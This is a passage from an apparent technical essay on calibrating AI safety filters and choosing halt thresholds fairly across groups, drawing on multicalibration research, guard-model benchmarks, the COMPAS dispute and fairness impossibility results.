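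Temperature scaling cannot fix the problem in the two-domain example because it applies the same curve to every request. Two requests that both score 10% will still have equal scores afterwards. Hu did not break the results down by group or dialect, so errors of this kind could have gone unnoticed.

Hu's test also has a much higher share of harmful items than ordinary traffic, so a provider would have to adjust the corrected scores for its own base rate of harm. A well-calibrated filter can still be inaccurate. OLMo 2 7B had one of the lowest calibration errors but missed 54% of harmful items. A filter that gave every request the base rate as its score would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

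Changing how a filter reaches its verdict may help too. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) describe a filter that measures whether the label "safe" or "unsafe" better explains the whole text. Its calibration error was 8.75 points, against 13.84 for Qwen3Guard. They argue that ordinary filters rely too much on suspicious phrases, and show cases where moving the words "credit card details" within a prompt reversed the verdict. Their filter also calculates its probabilities as if half of all requests were harmful, so they need the same adjustment.

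### The formal definition of multicalibration

A score can be calibrated for a whole group and still be unfair to people within it. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a lender that assigns everyone in a poor community the same low probability of repaying. If that number is the community's average, the score is calibrated there, but members who would reliably repay cannot get a loan. A filter that gives every cybersecurity question a risk score of 30% would be similarly unfair to defenders, because their questions would get the same score as attackers' questions.

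They therefore require calibration in many groups at once, including groups within groups. Let *x*ᵢ be the score of request *i*, and let *p*ᵢ be the true probability that it is harmful, given everything the filter can observe. For a group *S*, let *S*ᵥ be the members whose score is *v*. The score is α-calibrated on *S* if, for every value *v*,

| average of (*x*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ) over *S*ᵥ | ≤ α

The definition lets the provider exclude up to a fraction α of the group, so a few requests with an unusual score cannot make the score fail the calibration test. A score is α-multicalibrated on a collection of groups *C* if it is α-calibrated on every group in *C*.

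The groups can overlap. They can be as specific as "biology questions in Spanish from accounts less than a week old", if the available data show which requests belong. "Requests that turned out to be harmless" cannot be a group, because nobody can identify those requests in advance.

With a tolerance α of 2 percentage points, the score in the example fails in both domains, because the gaps are 5 and 20 points.

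### Finding the gaps and closing them

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues also give an algorithm that produces a multicalibrated score. It can start from a score of 50% for everyone or from an existing filter's scores.

1. Pick a group and a score band, such as domain A and scores near 10%. Skip the combination if it contains too few requests.
2. Use labelled requests to estimate how often requests in that combination are harmful.
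3. If the average score differs from that rate by more than the tolerance, shift all of those scores by the difference.
4. Repeat until no combination has a gap above the tolerance.

In the example, the algorithm lowers domain A's scores to 5% and raises domain B's to 30%. Suppose *C* also contains new accounts, which sent 1,500 of the requests in domain A and 500 of those in domain B. If 225 of the 1,500 are harmful, their rate is 15%, so the algorithm raises their scores from 5% to 15%. Of the 6,500 requests in domain A that still score 5%, only 175, or 2.7%, are harmful. Their scores are 2.3 points too high, so the algorithm lowers them as well. If 150 of the 500 new-account requests in domain B are harmful, their score of 30% is already right, and the algorithm stops.

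Since correcting one group can open a gap in another, it may seem that the process could go on forever. It can't, because every shift moves the scores closer to the truth overall. Take the sum of (*p*ᵢ − *x*ᵢ)² over all requests. If a combination has *n* requests and an average gap of *d*, shifting its scores by *d* changes the sum by

2*d* × *nd* − *nd*² = *nd*²

and this is always a reduction. The four shifts in the example reduce the sum by 20, 80, 15 and about 3.5. If the algorithm ignores combinations of fewer than 500 requests and gaps of less than 2 points, each shift removes at least 500 × 0.02² = 0.2. The sum for 10,000 requests cannot start above 10,000 or fall below zero, so there can be at most 50,000 shifts. In practice the algorithm has only estimates of the gaps, but Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that it still stops if the estimates are accurate enough relative to the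 tolerance.

The same argument explains why multicalibration reduces accuracy only slightly. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues show that a provider can make any existing score multicalibrated with almost no increase in squared error.

The number of labels is a bigger obstacle. If γ is the smallest group's share of traffic, a sufficient number is proportional to

log(number of groups) / (α^5.5 × γ^1.5)

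The number of labels required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, so adding groups increases it little. Halving the size of the smallest group multiplies it by about 2.8, and halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. These figures come from a worst-case guarantee, so a real filter may need fewer labels.

Some of the labels are needed to guard against overfitting. Which combinations the algorithm checks next depends partly on the results of earlier checks, so if it uses the same labels throughout, it can adjust scores to fit chance patterns in the sample. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by revealing a combination's estimated rate only when the current score is clearly wrong, and by adding noise to each check's result.

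### A test on unsafe answers

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, applied a version of this algorithm to a safety task. The language model Qwen3-8B estimated whether chatbot answers were unsafe, and people had already labelled the same answers. The researchers grouped the requests by topic, corrected the scores, and tested the corrected scores on 4,680 held-out examples.

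They report squared gaps, and taking square roots puts these in percentage points. In the worst topic, the typical gap between score and actual rate fell from about 74 points to 26. Averaged over topics, it fell from roughly 22 to 10. A gap of 26 points is still large, though some of it is probably due to chance, because each combination of topic and score band contained few test examples.

Topics can also be too broad for checking whether scores are accurate. In a separate experiment, Fedorova and colleagues predicted whether a model's answers to exam questions were correct. For computer-security questions with scores between 70% and 80%, the average score was 76.1% and 74.7% of answers were correct, which is a close match. But only 50.0% were correct when the model's written reasoning had seriously considered several possible answers, compared with 90.6% of the other 53 answers. The scores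 were too high for the first group and too low for the second, and these errors cancelled out, so a check by topic could not detect them. The sample is small, but a 40-point difference is unlikely to be due to chance.

### Finding groups that nobody listed

A provider can correct risk scores only for the groups it has thought of. *MCGRAD* (Tax, Haimovich and colleagues, 2025) reports that many engineers at Meta struggled to define the relevant groups. The paper introduces a tool, MCGrad, that needs only a list of features, such as age and country.

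MCGrad uses decision trees, which split the data into pieces by a few features and adjust the score in each piece. It includes the original score as a feature, so a tree can isolate, say, users in Brazil with scores between 10% and 20%. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues' algorithm checks such combinations of group and score range one at a time, while MCGrad's trees search for the ones with large errors. MCGrad then repeats the process on the corrected scores, because fixing one piece can introduce errors in another. It stops when another round would make predictions on held-back data worse, and it keeps the original score if the first round doesn't help.

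Tax and colleagues tested MCGrad on eleven public datasets, covering subjects such as income and loan defaults. Across a very large set of automatically generated groups, MCGrad reduced multicalibration error by 56% on average. The original algorithm reduced it by 1.4%, but it had been given only a short list of groups to correct. On that short list, MCGrad reduced the error by 54% and the original algorithm by 36%.

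Tax and colleagues report results for 147 of the hundreds of Meta models that use MCGrad. They ran live comparisons on 27 models that already had Platt scaling, a standard correction that fits one curve to all scores. The version with MCGrad did significantly better on 24 of them. On a second platform, they compared 120 models with and without MCGrad. Calibration error improved for 86% of those models, with a median reduction of 54%. A measure of how well the models rank positive cases above negative ones rose by a median of only 0.3%. On most models, MCGrad made the probabilities more accurate without much changing which items ranked highest.

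The 27 live comparisons are better evidence than the results from the second platform. The models there had no comparable correction, and a simpler one might have achieved much of the same gain. The production figures aren't broken down by group, so they don't directly show that MCGrad corrected the scores for the groups it was meant to help. Tax and colleagues also had not tried it on text. A safety filter could supply features such as domain, language, account age and type of tenant, but whether MCGrad would work as well there is unknown.

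It can also increase calibration error. When Tax and colleagues repeated the comparison on 65 models, the error rose by at least 26% for the worst tenth. They had examined some of the earlier failures and traced most of them to engineers' mistakes, such as training and testing on different populations. A safety filter can face that mismatch even without such mistakes, because attackers change what they send.

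### When the definition of harm changes

Everything so far assumes that people agree on what counts as harmful. Ding and colleagues compared strict, moderate and loose rules using a test called FlexBench. Annotators sorted its 4,000 items, half prompts and half answers, into five tiers of severity: benign, low, moderate, high and extreme. The strict rules count everything above benign as harmful, the moderate rules everything above low, and the loose rules only high and extreme.

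As the rules loosened, F1 on prompts also fell for WildGuard, from 78.8 to 59.2, and for BingoGuard, from 81.8 to 68.3, as it had for Qwen3Guard. GPT-5, which received written rules for each level instead of a cutoff, varied between 71.0 and 77.6. The results for answers were less regular. The last row below is calculated from the mix of items in the test.

| F1 on answers | Strict | Moderate | Loose |
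|---|---:|---:|---:|
| FlexGuard | 75.8 | 82.7 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3Guard | 69.2 | 81.2 | 79.5 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 66.7 | 70.5 | 69.7 |
| WildGuard | 66.7 | 54.5 | 74.6 |
| Halting everything | 66.7 | 54.5 | 40.0 |

WildGuard's results under the strict and moderate rules match those of a filter that halts everything. Ding and colleagues chose each cutoff by maximising F1 on a small sample, which for WildGuard probably produced a cutoff that nearly every answer exceeded. So part of the apparent damage from changing the rules may come from how they chose the cutoffs. A provider that tunes its own filter this way should check the false-halt rate separately, because a filter that halts every harmless request can still have an F1 of 66.7.

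FlexGuard averaged 81.8 on prompts across the three levels, against 77.3 for the best competitor. On answers, it averaged 80.3 against 77.4. When Ding and colleagues trained the same underlying model only on the labels "safe" and "unsafe", it averaged 64.3 on prompts. Turning those labels into a spread of low and high scores between 0 and 100 raised the average only to 64.6, and performance at the worst level fell from 59.5 to 51.9. The large gains appeared after an AI judge graded the severity of each training item using written criteria. A continuous score therefore helps when the training data contain information about severity, which a provider can't get by relabelling old yes-or-no decisions.

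Ding and colleagues call FlexGuard's score calibrated because they adjusted it to agree with the safe and unsafe labels, but the score still measures severity, which the cost rule counts in C_miss. A crude insult is almost certainly offensive but does little damage, whereas a question about a virus is probably innocent but could contribute to a catastrophe. To use the cost rule with several severity levels, a provider could instead estimate the probability that a request belongs in each level and check each probability for gaps between groups.

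### One threshold for groups with equal costs

A multicalibrated score corresponds to about the same chance of harm in every group the provider checked. If C_miss and C_false are also the same in two groups, the cost rule gives both groups the same threshold. A separate threshold for one group could then help only by correcting for calibration gaps smaller than the tolerance.

After the corrections in the earlier example, a filter with a 9.2% threshold halts requests from domain B and from new accounts in domain A, and answers the other 6,500. The total loss falls from 90,000 to about 44,000 at the same threshold. The filter will still halt innocent users more often in domain B than in domain A, because a larger share of domain B's requests are harmful.

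Multicalibration removes the need to vary thresholds to compensate for a score that is wrong by different amounts in different places. Biology and coding still warrant different thresholds, because a missed harm in biology can be far worse. If a provider has to loosen its threshold for one language or type of customer, even though errors there have the same consequences as elsewhere, it should suspect that the score is miscalibrated for that group.

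One objection to calling this uniform treatment is that two people can send the same words and get different scores because one of them has a new account. The provider still treats groups differently, but the difference is hidden in the score. Most people would probably accept a correction based on account age, but many would object to one based on nationality, which the law forbids in some settings. The provider can leave nationality out of the correction, but then the score is no longer guaranteed to be calibrated for each nationality.

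### Where the labels fall short

All of these methods depend on labels, but confirmed cases of catastrophic misuse are too rare to divide by group and score band. A provider can instead calibrate the score for a broader category that has enough examples, such as dual-use virology. The score is then the probability that a request belongs to that category, but someone still has to judge how often such requests lead to harm.

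Small tenants have the same problem with ordinary harms. Suppose a clinic sends 2,000 requests a month, and reviewers read them all and find two harmful ones. The observed rate is 0.1%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 0.01% to 0.36%. Pooling fifty similar clinics would give around 100 harmful requests and a much more precise estimate. But a clinic that differs from the rest would get a score based on their average, like the reliable borrowers in the poor community.

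Corrections also go out of date. Fedorova and colleagues fitted corrections on one set of exam or trivia questions and applied them to another, in twelve pairings. When they grouped questions only by topic, the corrected scores were worse than the uncorrected ones in three pairings, and in one of these the squared error rose from 0.23 to 0.43. When they added groups based on the model's reasoning, the corrected scores were better in eleven pairings. Those questions did not come from people trying to defeat the correction. Attackers can look for groups with low scores and imitate them, so a provider needs fresh labels after every new kind of attack, when it has the fewest.

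Finally, the labels may be wrong in ways that differ between groups. Suppose 50 of 1,000 messages in some dialect are harmful, and raters who don't know the dialect wrongly mark another 50 as harmful. A score of 10% will then look calibrated, although the true rate is 5%. More labels from the same raters would only make the score match their mistakes more closely, and Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that multicalibration does not address unfair data. To find such mistakes, a provider could ask people who know the dialect to label the same messages and compare the two rates of harmful labels. Severity is hard to label even with training and written criteria. In Ding and colleagues' work, an AI annotator and the human annotators agreed on only 69.9% of prompts and 63.2% of answers.

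## Choosing which errors to equalise between groups

A filter can use a well-calibrated score, apply one threshold to everyone, and still stop innocent people in one group far more often than in another. People disagree about whether that is unfair. Much of the mathematics on the subject came out of a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict whether a defendant will commit another crime.

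### The COMPAS dispute

COMPAS gives each defendant a risk score from 1 to 10. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica compared the scores of 6,150 black and white defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrest records over the next two years. It treated a score of 5 or more as "higher risk" and a new arrest as reoffending. The figures below come from ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*.

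| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---:|---:|
| Reoffended within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Did not reoffend: share rated higher risk | 45% | 23% |
| Reoffended: share rated low risk | 28% | 48% |
| Rated higher risk: share who reoffended | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased, because black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be rated higher-risk. Northpointe, which made COMPAS, replied that a higher-risk rating was about equally likely to be right for both groups. It called the unequal errors "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" on groups whose scores differ.

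ProPublica replied that COMPAS had rated 59% of black defendants as higher risk when only 51% reoffended, and 35% of white defendants when 39% did. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because the share of people above a threshold depends on where the threshold is set and doesn't have to match the share who reoffend. ProPublica made a stronger argument when it said that the two sides were judging the ratings from different perspectives. A judge wants to know how often a rating is right, while a defendant who won't reoffend wants to know the chance of being rated higher risk.

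*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) also found that a processing error in ProPublica's data had raised the overall reoffending rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. The error changed the share of ratings that were right but barely affected the false positive and false negative rates, so the disparity ProPublica reported remains. A provider could make the same mistake by reviewing a sample with too many harmful requests. Its error rates might be correct while its estimate of how many halts are justified is much too high.

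### An identity that connects the errors

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that Northpointe's equal reliability and ProPublica's unequal errors follow from the same arithmetic. Applied to a safety filter, it uses four quantities:

- *p* now stands for a group's base rate.
- FPR, the false positive rate, is the share of harmless requests that the filter stops.
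- FNR, the false negative rate, is the share of harmful requests that it lets through.
- PPV, the positive predictive value, is the share of halts that hit a harmful request.

Out of *N* requests, *pN* are harmful, and the filter stops (1 − FNR) × *pN* of those. For each correct halt there are (1 − PPV) / PPV false ones. Multiplying the two gives the number of false halts, and dividing that by the number of harmless requests, (1 − *p*)*N*, gives

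FPR = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × (1 − FNR)

Suppose two groups with different base rates each send 10,000 requests, and a filter has a PPV of 0.8 and an FNR of 0.2 in both.

| | Base rate 10% | Base rate 2% |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful requests | 1,000 | 200 |
| Harmful, stopped | 800 | 160 |
| False halts | 200 | 40 |
| Harmless requests | 9,000 | 9,800 |
| Share of harmless requests stopped | 1 in 45 | 1 in 245 |

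In both groups, four out of five halts are correct and the filter catches four out of five harmful requests. But the filter is more than five times as likely to halt a harmless request from the group with more harmful traffic than one from the other group.

The provider can't close that gap without creating another. It could tighten the threshold for the 2% group until the filter stops 1 in 45 harmless requests, as it does in the 10% group. That would produce about 218 false halts, so even if the filter caught all 200 harmful requests, fewer than half of its halts in the 2% group would be correct. Or the provider could loosen the threshold for the 10% group until the filter stops only 1 in 245 harmless requests, or about 37 in total. If 80% of halts there were still correct, the filter would stop only about 147 of the 1,000 harmful requests. In practice, it would catch more than that because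 a looser threshold would make the remaining halts more reliable, but its halts would then be more reliable in the 10% group than in the 2% group.

If the base rate of harmful requests differs between groups but a filter's positive predictive value (PPV), the share of its halts that are correct, is the same, its false positive and false negative rates generally cannot both be the same across groups. The exception is a filter whose halts are always correct. Its PPV is 1 and its false positive rate is zero in every group, and its false negative rates can also be equal, for example if it misses half of the harmful requests in each group.

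We can also use the identity to estimate the gap that base rates alone would produce. If COMPAS's PPV and FNR for black and white defendants had both matched the values ProPublica found for defendants of all races together, the false positive rates would have been about 42% for black defendants and 26% for white defendants. The actual rates were 45% and 23%, so on ProPublica's counts the difference in base rates accounts for about three quarters of the gap. Chouldechova found that a large imbalance remained at a much higher cutoff for "higher risk" than ProPublica's, which some critics thought was too low.

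### The same conflict in the scores

A provider might hope to avoid the conflict by working with scores instead of yes-or-no decisions. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that this doesn't work. They consider three conditions that a fair score might meet for two groups:

- Calibration within groups: the score is calibrated in each group separately.
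- Balance for the negative class: harmless requests have the same average score in both groups.
- Balance for the positive class: harmful requests have the same average score in both groups.

A score can meet all three conditions only if the groups have equal base rates or the filter can predict perfectly, meaning that what it observes about a request settles whether the request is harmful.

The reason takes only a few lines. If scores are calibrated within a group, their average equals the group's base rate. Let *x* be the average score of harmless requests and *y* the average score of harmful ones. Then

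(1 − *p*)*x* + *py* = *p*, or *x* = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*)

If a calibrated filter gives harmful requests an average risk score of 60% in both groups, it must give harmless requests an average of about 4.4% in the group where 10% of requests are harmful, and 0.8% in the group where 2% are. Both averages can match across groups with different base rates only if the filter predicts perfectly, scoring every harmful request 100% and every harmless one 0%.

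Kleinberg and colleagues also prove an approximate version. If a score comes close to meeting all three conditions, the groups must have nearly equal base rates or the predictions must be nearly perfect. The result applies to human reviewers as well as software because it doesn't depend on the scoring method. It doesn't determine which condition to give up, and they make no recommendation.

### Separate thresholds for equal error rates

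*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) proposes keeping error rates equal across groups and letting the thresholds differ. Its main criterion, equalised odds, requires the same false positive and false negative rates in every group. A weaker criterion, equal opportunity, requires equal error rates only among people who deserve the better outcome, such as borrowers who would repay. For a filter, the better outcome is an answer, so equal opportunity means stopping the same share of harmless requests in each group.

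A provider can meet either criterion without retraining its filter. It needs each request's score and group, plus enough labelled examples to estimate the error rates at each threshold. For equal opportunity, it picks a threshold for each group that gives the chosen false-halt rate. Equalised odds is harder because each group's threshold has to match both error rates across groups, so Hardt and colleagues allow some decisions to be random.

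Equalising the odds between groups can require random decisions, which can look strange in a safety filter. Suppose a filter gives only yes-or-no verdicts. It stops 2% of harmless requests in both English and Welsh, but catches 80% of harmful requests in English and 60% in Welsh. No adjustment of its verdicts can raise the Welsh catch rate to 80% without many more false halts. To equalise the odds at the Welsh level, the provider would have to randomly let through a quarter of the English requests that the filter flags and randomly stop about 1 in 195 of those it would have answered. Missed harms in English would double, and Welsh speakers would gain nothing directly.

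Hardt and colleagues' best argument is that equalised odds gives a lender a reason to collect better data. If a lender is bad at judging applicants from one group, those applicants normally suffer for it. Under equalised odds, the lender loses money across all groups until it gets better at judging that one. They also point out that their criteria always allow a perfectly accurate predictor, whereas statistical parity, which requires that the same share of each group gets the better outcome, forbids one whenever the groups' true rates differ.

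The incentive is weaker for an AI provider. A bank that approves a bad loan loses its own money, but when a filter misses a request that leads to a cyberattack, the harm usually falls on someone with no connection to the provider. The provider may lose money through liability or bad publicity, though probably much less than a bank loses on a default.

### The cost of leaving a single threshold

In *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness*, Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues (2017) studied whether to detain defendants before trial. They counted the violent crimes that detention prevents and subtracted a fixed cost, *c*, for each person detained. As under the cost rule, the best policy is then to detain everyone whose true probability of committing a violent crime is above a single threshold, *c*, whatever their race. This assumes that the probabilities are right and the costs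 are the same for everyone.

They also prove that if a policymaker insists on equal detention rates or equal false positive rates, the best available policy uses a different threshold for each group. Such a policy might detain black defendants whose risk is at least 20% and white defendants whose risk is at least 10%.

Separate thresholds prevent fewer harms than a single threshold would for the same number of halts. Suppose a filter halts requests from one group when the chance of harm reaches 2%, and requests from another when it reaches 0.5%. It answers 1,000 requests from the first group that each have a 1.5% chance of being harmful, and halts 1,000 from the second that each have a 0.7% chance. Halting the first 1,000 and answering the second would prevent about 15 harms instead of 7.

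To find out how large the loss could be in practice, Corbett-Davies and colleagues built their own risk model for 3,377 defendants from Broward County. They fixed the share detained at 30% and compared each fairness rule with a single threshold.

| Fairness rule | Increase in violent crime by released defendants | Detainees whom a single threshold would release |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal detention rates | 9% | 17% |
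| Equal false positive rates | 7% | 14% |
| Equal detention rates among people with similar numbers of convictions | 4% | 10% |

The single threshold had a drawback too, because it detained 40% of black defendants and 18% of white ones. Among people who did not go on to commit a violent crime, it detained 32% of black defendants and 14% of white ones. Corbett-Davies and colleagues do not claim that avoiding a 7% rise in violent crime is obviously worth that disparity.

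The percentages come from one county and should not be applied to AI filters, where almost nobody in any group is an attacker. But the direction of the result holds wherever its assumptions hold. The size of the loss depends on how far apart the group thresholds have to be.

Corbett-Davies and colleagues also suggest ways to reduce the burden on innocent people while keeping a single threshold. A court can gather more information, raise the threshold for everyone, or replace jail with supervision so that mistakes do less damage. Sending a halted request to a weaker model, as Anthropic does, is similar to replacing jail with supervision. Some groups still have their requests halted more often than others, but each halt does less harm.

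### Requests that were never close to the threshold

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018) argue in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* that error rates are a poor test of discrimination, quite apart from the drawbacks of equalising them. A threshold matters most to people just above or below it. A false positive rate is an average over all innocent people, including those whom no sensible threshold would catch, so two groups can have different rates even when everyone faces the same standard. Economists call this the problem of infra-marginality.

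Hébert-Johnson and colleagues illustrate it with a weather forecast. A forecaster gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city 20%. It rains on eight days in the first city and two in the second, so the forecasts matched how often it rained. If people carry umbrellas whenever the chance is above 50%, those in the rainy city carry them on both of their dry days, a false positive rate of 100%. Those in the dry city never carry one, so their rate is zero. Nobody could have identified the rainy city's dry days in advance, though its mayor could complain that they were just as dry as the other city's.

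For a filter, the problem is worse because a tenant can change its own error rate without changing how the filter treats anyone. The group with the 2% base rate had 40 false halts among 9,800 harmless requests. If it adds 9,800 automated status checks that the filter never stops, its false-halt rate falls from 1 in 245 to 1 in 490, although the same 40 requests are still halted. A provider that sets thresholds to equalise these rates would then tighten this tenant's threshold and halt more harmless requests from its real users.

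Equal base rates don't remove the problem either. Suppose two groups each send 10,000 requests, of which 200 are harmful, and the filter stops any request with at least a 10% chance of being harmful. In one group, every request has a 2% chance, so the filter stops nothing. In the other, 1,000 requests have an 11% chance and the other 9,000 have a 1% chance. The filter stops the 1,000, including 890 harmless ones, or about 9% of the group's harmless requests. Corbett-Davies and colleagues make the same point with simulated data. Kleinberg and colleagues' exception for equal base rates therefore guarantees only that some score can meet all three conditions, such as one that gives every request the same number. A useful score may still fail to meet them.

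A gap in error rates can still be harmful. A filter that reads one dialect badly will also produce a gap, and the error rates alone cannot distinguish that from a real difference in risk. *Quantifying Infra-Marginality and Its Trade-off with Group Fairness* (2019) supplies part of a test by proving that, for well-behaved data and within a margin, a more accurate classifier comes closer to treating equally risky people alike. The result holds for each group separately, so a filter that is inaccurate for one dialect fails to hold that dialect's speakers to the common standard, even if the nominal cutoff is the same for everyone.

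### Group treatment hidden inside a score

Corbett-Davies and Goel show that keeping group membership out of the system, which is many people's first instinct, can hurt the group it is meant to protect. Women in Broward County with a COMPAS score of 7 reoffended less than half the time, about as often as men who scored 5. More than 60% of men who scored 7 reoffended. A court that ignores sex and detains everyone with a score of at least 7 will therefore detain women while releasing men who are just as likely to reoffend. Wisconsin uses risk tools designed separately for women and men, and its Supreme Court accepted this because it makes the scores more accurate.

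Some researchers have tried a compromise that uses group labels to train the system but removes them when it makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, found that the system usually still treats groups differently, because it learns to adjust its decisions using features that correlate with group membership. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) gives the example of a system that uses hair length as a proxy for gender, so that a woman with short hair misses the adjustment and a man with long hair gets it.

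A filter could develop the same fault. Suppose a provider wants equal false-halt rates for British and American users, trains the filter to produce them, and then hides each user's country from it. The filter might learn to lower the score of any request that contains the spelling "colour". A British user who writes in American English would get no benefit, and an American attacker could get a lower score by using that spelling. Lipton and colleagues also show that, for the same reduction in disparity, these methods generally lose more accuracy than openly treating the groups differently. A provider with good reason to treat two groups differently should therefore do so openly, so that an auditor can check the reason.

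A provider can also favour one group while applying a single threshold to calibrated scores. Corbett-Davies and colleagues imagine a decision-maker who wants to release every white defendant, so he ignores their individual records and gives each of them the average risk for white defendants, 20%. He sorts black defendants accurately into risks of 10%, 20% and 40%, then detains anyone above 30%. His scores are calibrated for both races, but he never detains a white defendant. An AI provider could do the same for a large tenant by giving each of its requests the tenant's average risk score. Multicalibration would expose this if the provider also checked groups within the tenant, such as requests for attack code.

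### Replies to the case for one threshold

The argument for a single threshold depends on adding up the harm from errors across everyone. Lecture notes from the University of Toronto reply that the dispute is about whether to judge thresholds that way. An innocent person in a high-risk group is halted more often because of what other members of the group do, and less total harm is little comfort to that person. Someone can reasonably prefer slightly more harm overall if it spreads the burden of preventing harm more evenly.

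The cost rule can account for part of this disagreement. Corbett-Davies and Goel accept that detaining a black defendant might, hypothetically, do more social damage than detaining a white one, and that this could justify separate thresholds. If a false halt does twice as much damage in one group, perhaps because its members have no other source of medical advice, C_false rises from 1 to 2. With the cost of a missed harm set at 99, the threshold for that group rises from 1% to about 2%. The provider then has to defend a claim about the damage a false halt does, which people can examine, instead of a target for error rates that could require almost any threshold.

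Other critics think the impossibility results matter less in practice than in theory. Hoze's *The Fairness Impossibility Theorem* cites Bell, Solano-Kamaiko, Nov and Stoyanovich (2023), who argue that the conflict eases if people accept small differences between groups, of about 2 to 10%. Whether this helps with filters depends on how we measure a difference. False-halt rates of 1 in 45 and 1 in 245 are less than 2 percentage points apart, so they would fall within a tolerance set in percentage points. But the higher rate is more than five times the lower one. Someone who sends 100 harmless requests a day would be halted more than twice a day at the higher rate, and once every two or three days at the lower. When most requests are harmless, a tolerance in percentage points allows almost any difference, so a ratio is usually the better measure.

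Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues expanded the 2018 paper in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (2023). They argue that popular fairness definitions typically lead to Pareto dominated policies, meaning that another policy would do better on one goal without doing worse on the others. In college admissions, for instance, following such definitions can reduce the diversity of the student body. They suggest, in effect, that a policymaker who cares about diversity should aim for it directly. *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems* (2026) examines how infra-marginality affects perceived fairness. Perceptions matter to a provider even if they don't settle what is fair, because users who think a filter is biased may leave or stop reporting its mistakes.

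A single threshold on a well-checked score seems the better default for groups of people. It stops more harm for the same number of halts and treats requests of equal risk the same way. A large gap between groups in false halts is still a good reason to look for faults in the filter. A provider that finds none should see whether it can make halts less disruptive before it considers separate thresholds.

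### Group cutoffs in employment tests

Section 106 of the US Civil Rights Act of 1991 made it illegal to use different cutoff scores for employment-related tests on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The provision, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 42—The Public Health and Welfare § 2000e–2*, also forbids adjusting scores or otherwise altering results on those grounds. An employer therefore can't require 70 points from one race and 60 from another, or keep the cutoff at 70 and add 10 points to the scores of one race.

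This provision covers the selection or referral of people for jobs and promotions, so it does not govern AI safety filters. It also contains no rule on customer type or subject matter. Other laws may restrict how a company treats users of different races or nationalities, but this one does not ban varying halt thresholds.

The comparison is still useful because the same statute limits unequal outcomes. If a test screens out more people of one race, the employer must show that the test is job-related and necessary to the business. Even then, the employer can lose if it refuses to adopt a suitable alternative. Congress thus let people challenge a bad test but barred employers from fixing it by giving each race its own cutoff. A provider that followed the same approach would respond to an unjustified gap by improving or replacing its filter. The comparison is limited because the 1991 act left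 lawful affirmative action and court-ordered remedies in place, according to *Civil Rights Act of 1991* (1991) by the EEOC, the federal agency that enforces employment discrimination law.

The employment rule is also stricter than Corbett-Davies and Goel's position. They want one threshold but would let the score depend on sex or race where that makes it more accurate, as in Wisconsin. Doing that with a hiring test would probably count as altering its results. For pretrial detention, Corbett-Davies and colleagues expect separate thresholds by race to face strict scrutiny, the toughest test US courts apply under the Constitution's equal protection guarantee. That guarantee restricts the government, so it would not normally apply to a private company's filter.

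### How far this applies to customers and domains

Chouldechova's identity holds for any two sets of requests, including those from two tenants or in two domains. A provider whose contracts promise every tenant the same false-halt rate, the same miss rate and equally reliable halts will break at least one of those promises unless base rates are equal or the filter makes no false halts.

The moral reasons for equalising errors between racial groups carry over less well to customers. People cannot choose their race, and courts and employers have long used it against them. Working on a bank's security team is a choice, and it can be direct evidence of why someone wants to see attack code. Treating that team differently from an anonymous user needs a good reason, but not the kind of justification that a racial threshold would need.

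The case for equalising error rates is even weaker between domains. The same person may ask about both proteins and Python, and a subject can't be treated unfairly. Equalising false-halt rates between biology and coding would override the difference in C_miss, which is the main reason to set their thresholds separately. Biologists do bear most of the false halts in biology, which is a reason to include the harm to them in C_false, but it doesn't entitle them to the same error rate as programmers.

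Equal false-halt rates are a risky target because attackers, unlike defendants, can move to whichever group has the looser threshold. The group with more harmful traffic usually has the higher false-halt rate, so equalising the rates means loosening its threshold. That attracts more attackers, which raises the group's base rate. If the provider then recalibrates its scores, harmless requests in that group will score higher and be halted more often, and the provider will have to loosen the threshold again to keep the rates equal. Kleinberg and colleagues' theorem describes the groups at one moment and does not cover this feedback.

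Errors also accumulate differently, because COMPAS rates a defendant once for each arrest, while a filter may check one developer's requests a thousand times a day. If the filter wrongly halts 1 in 245 harmless requests, a developer who sends 1,000 a day gets about four false halts daily. At a rate of 1 in 45, someone who sends five a day gets one every nine days. The second person looks worse off when halts are compared per request, but the developer probably has more reason to complain. A provider should therefore decide whether it cares about halts per request or halts per person before it compares groups.

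Perhaps the largest difference is who suffers from missed harms. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that people the victim knows commit most violent crime, so the community that bears the burden of detention also gets most of the safety benefit. In that case, if burdens are about equal for everyone, the threshold that is best for society is also best for each community. They warn that a single threshold may not be right when decisions have large effects on others.

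The harms a filter misses fall mostly on outsiders. If the provider loosened the threshold for the earlier group, which had 200 false halts and a 10% base rate, until only 37 false halts remained, it would spare 163 harmless requests. If the change also let 300 more harmful requests through, the group's honest members would benefit, but hospitals, companies and strangers would bear most of the damage. These victims belong to neither group, so no measure of fairness between the two groups includes them. The cost rule does include them, as long as C_miss covers harm to everyone and not only to the provider and its customers.

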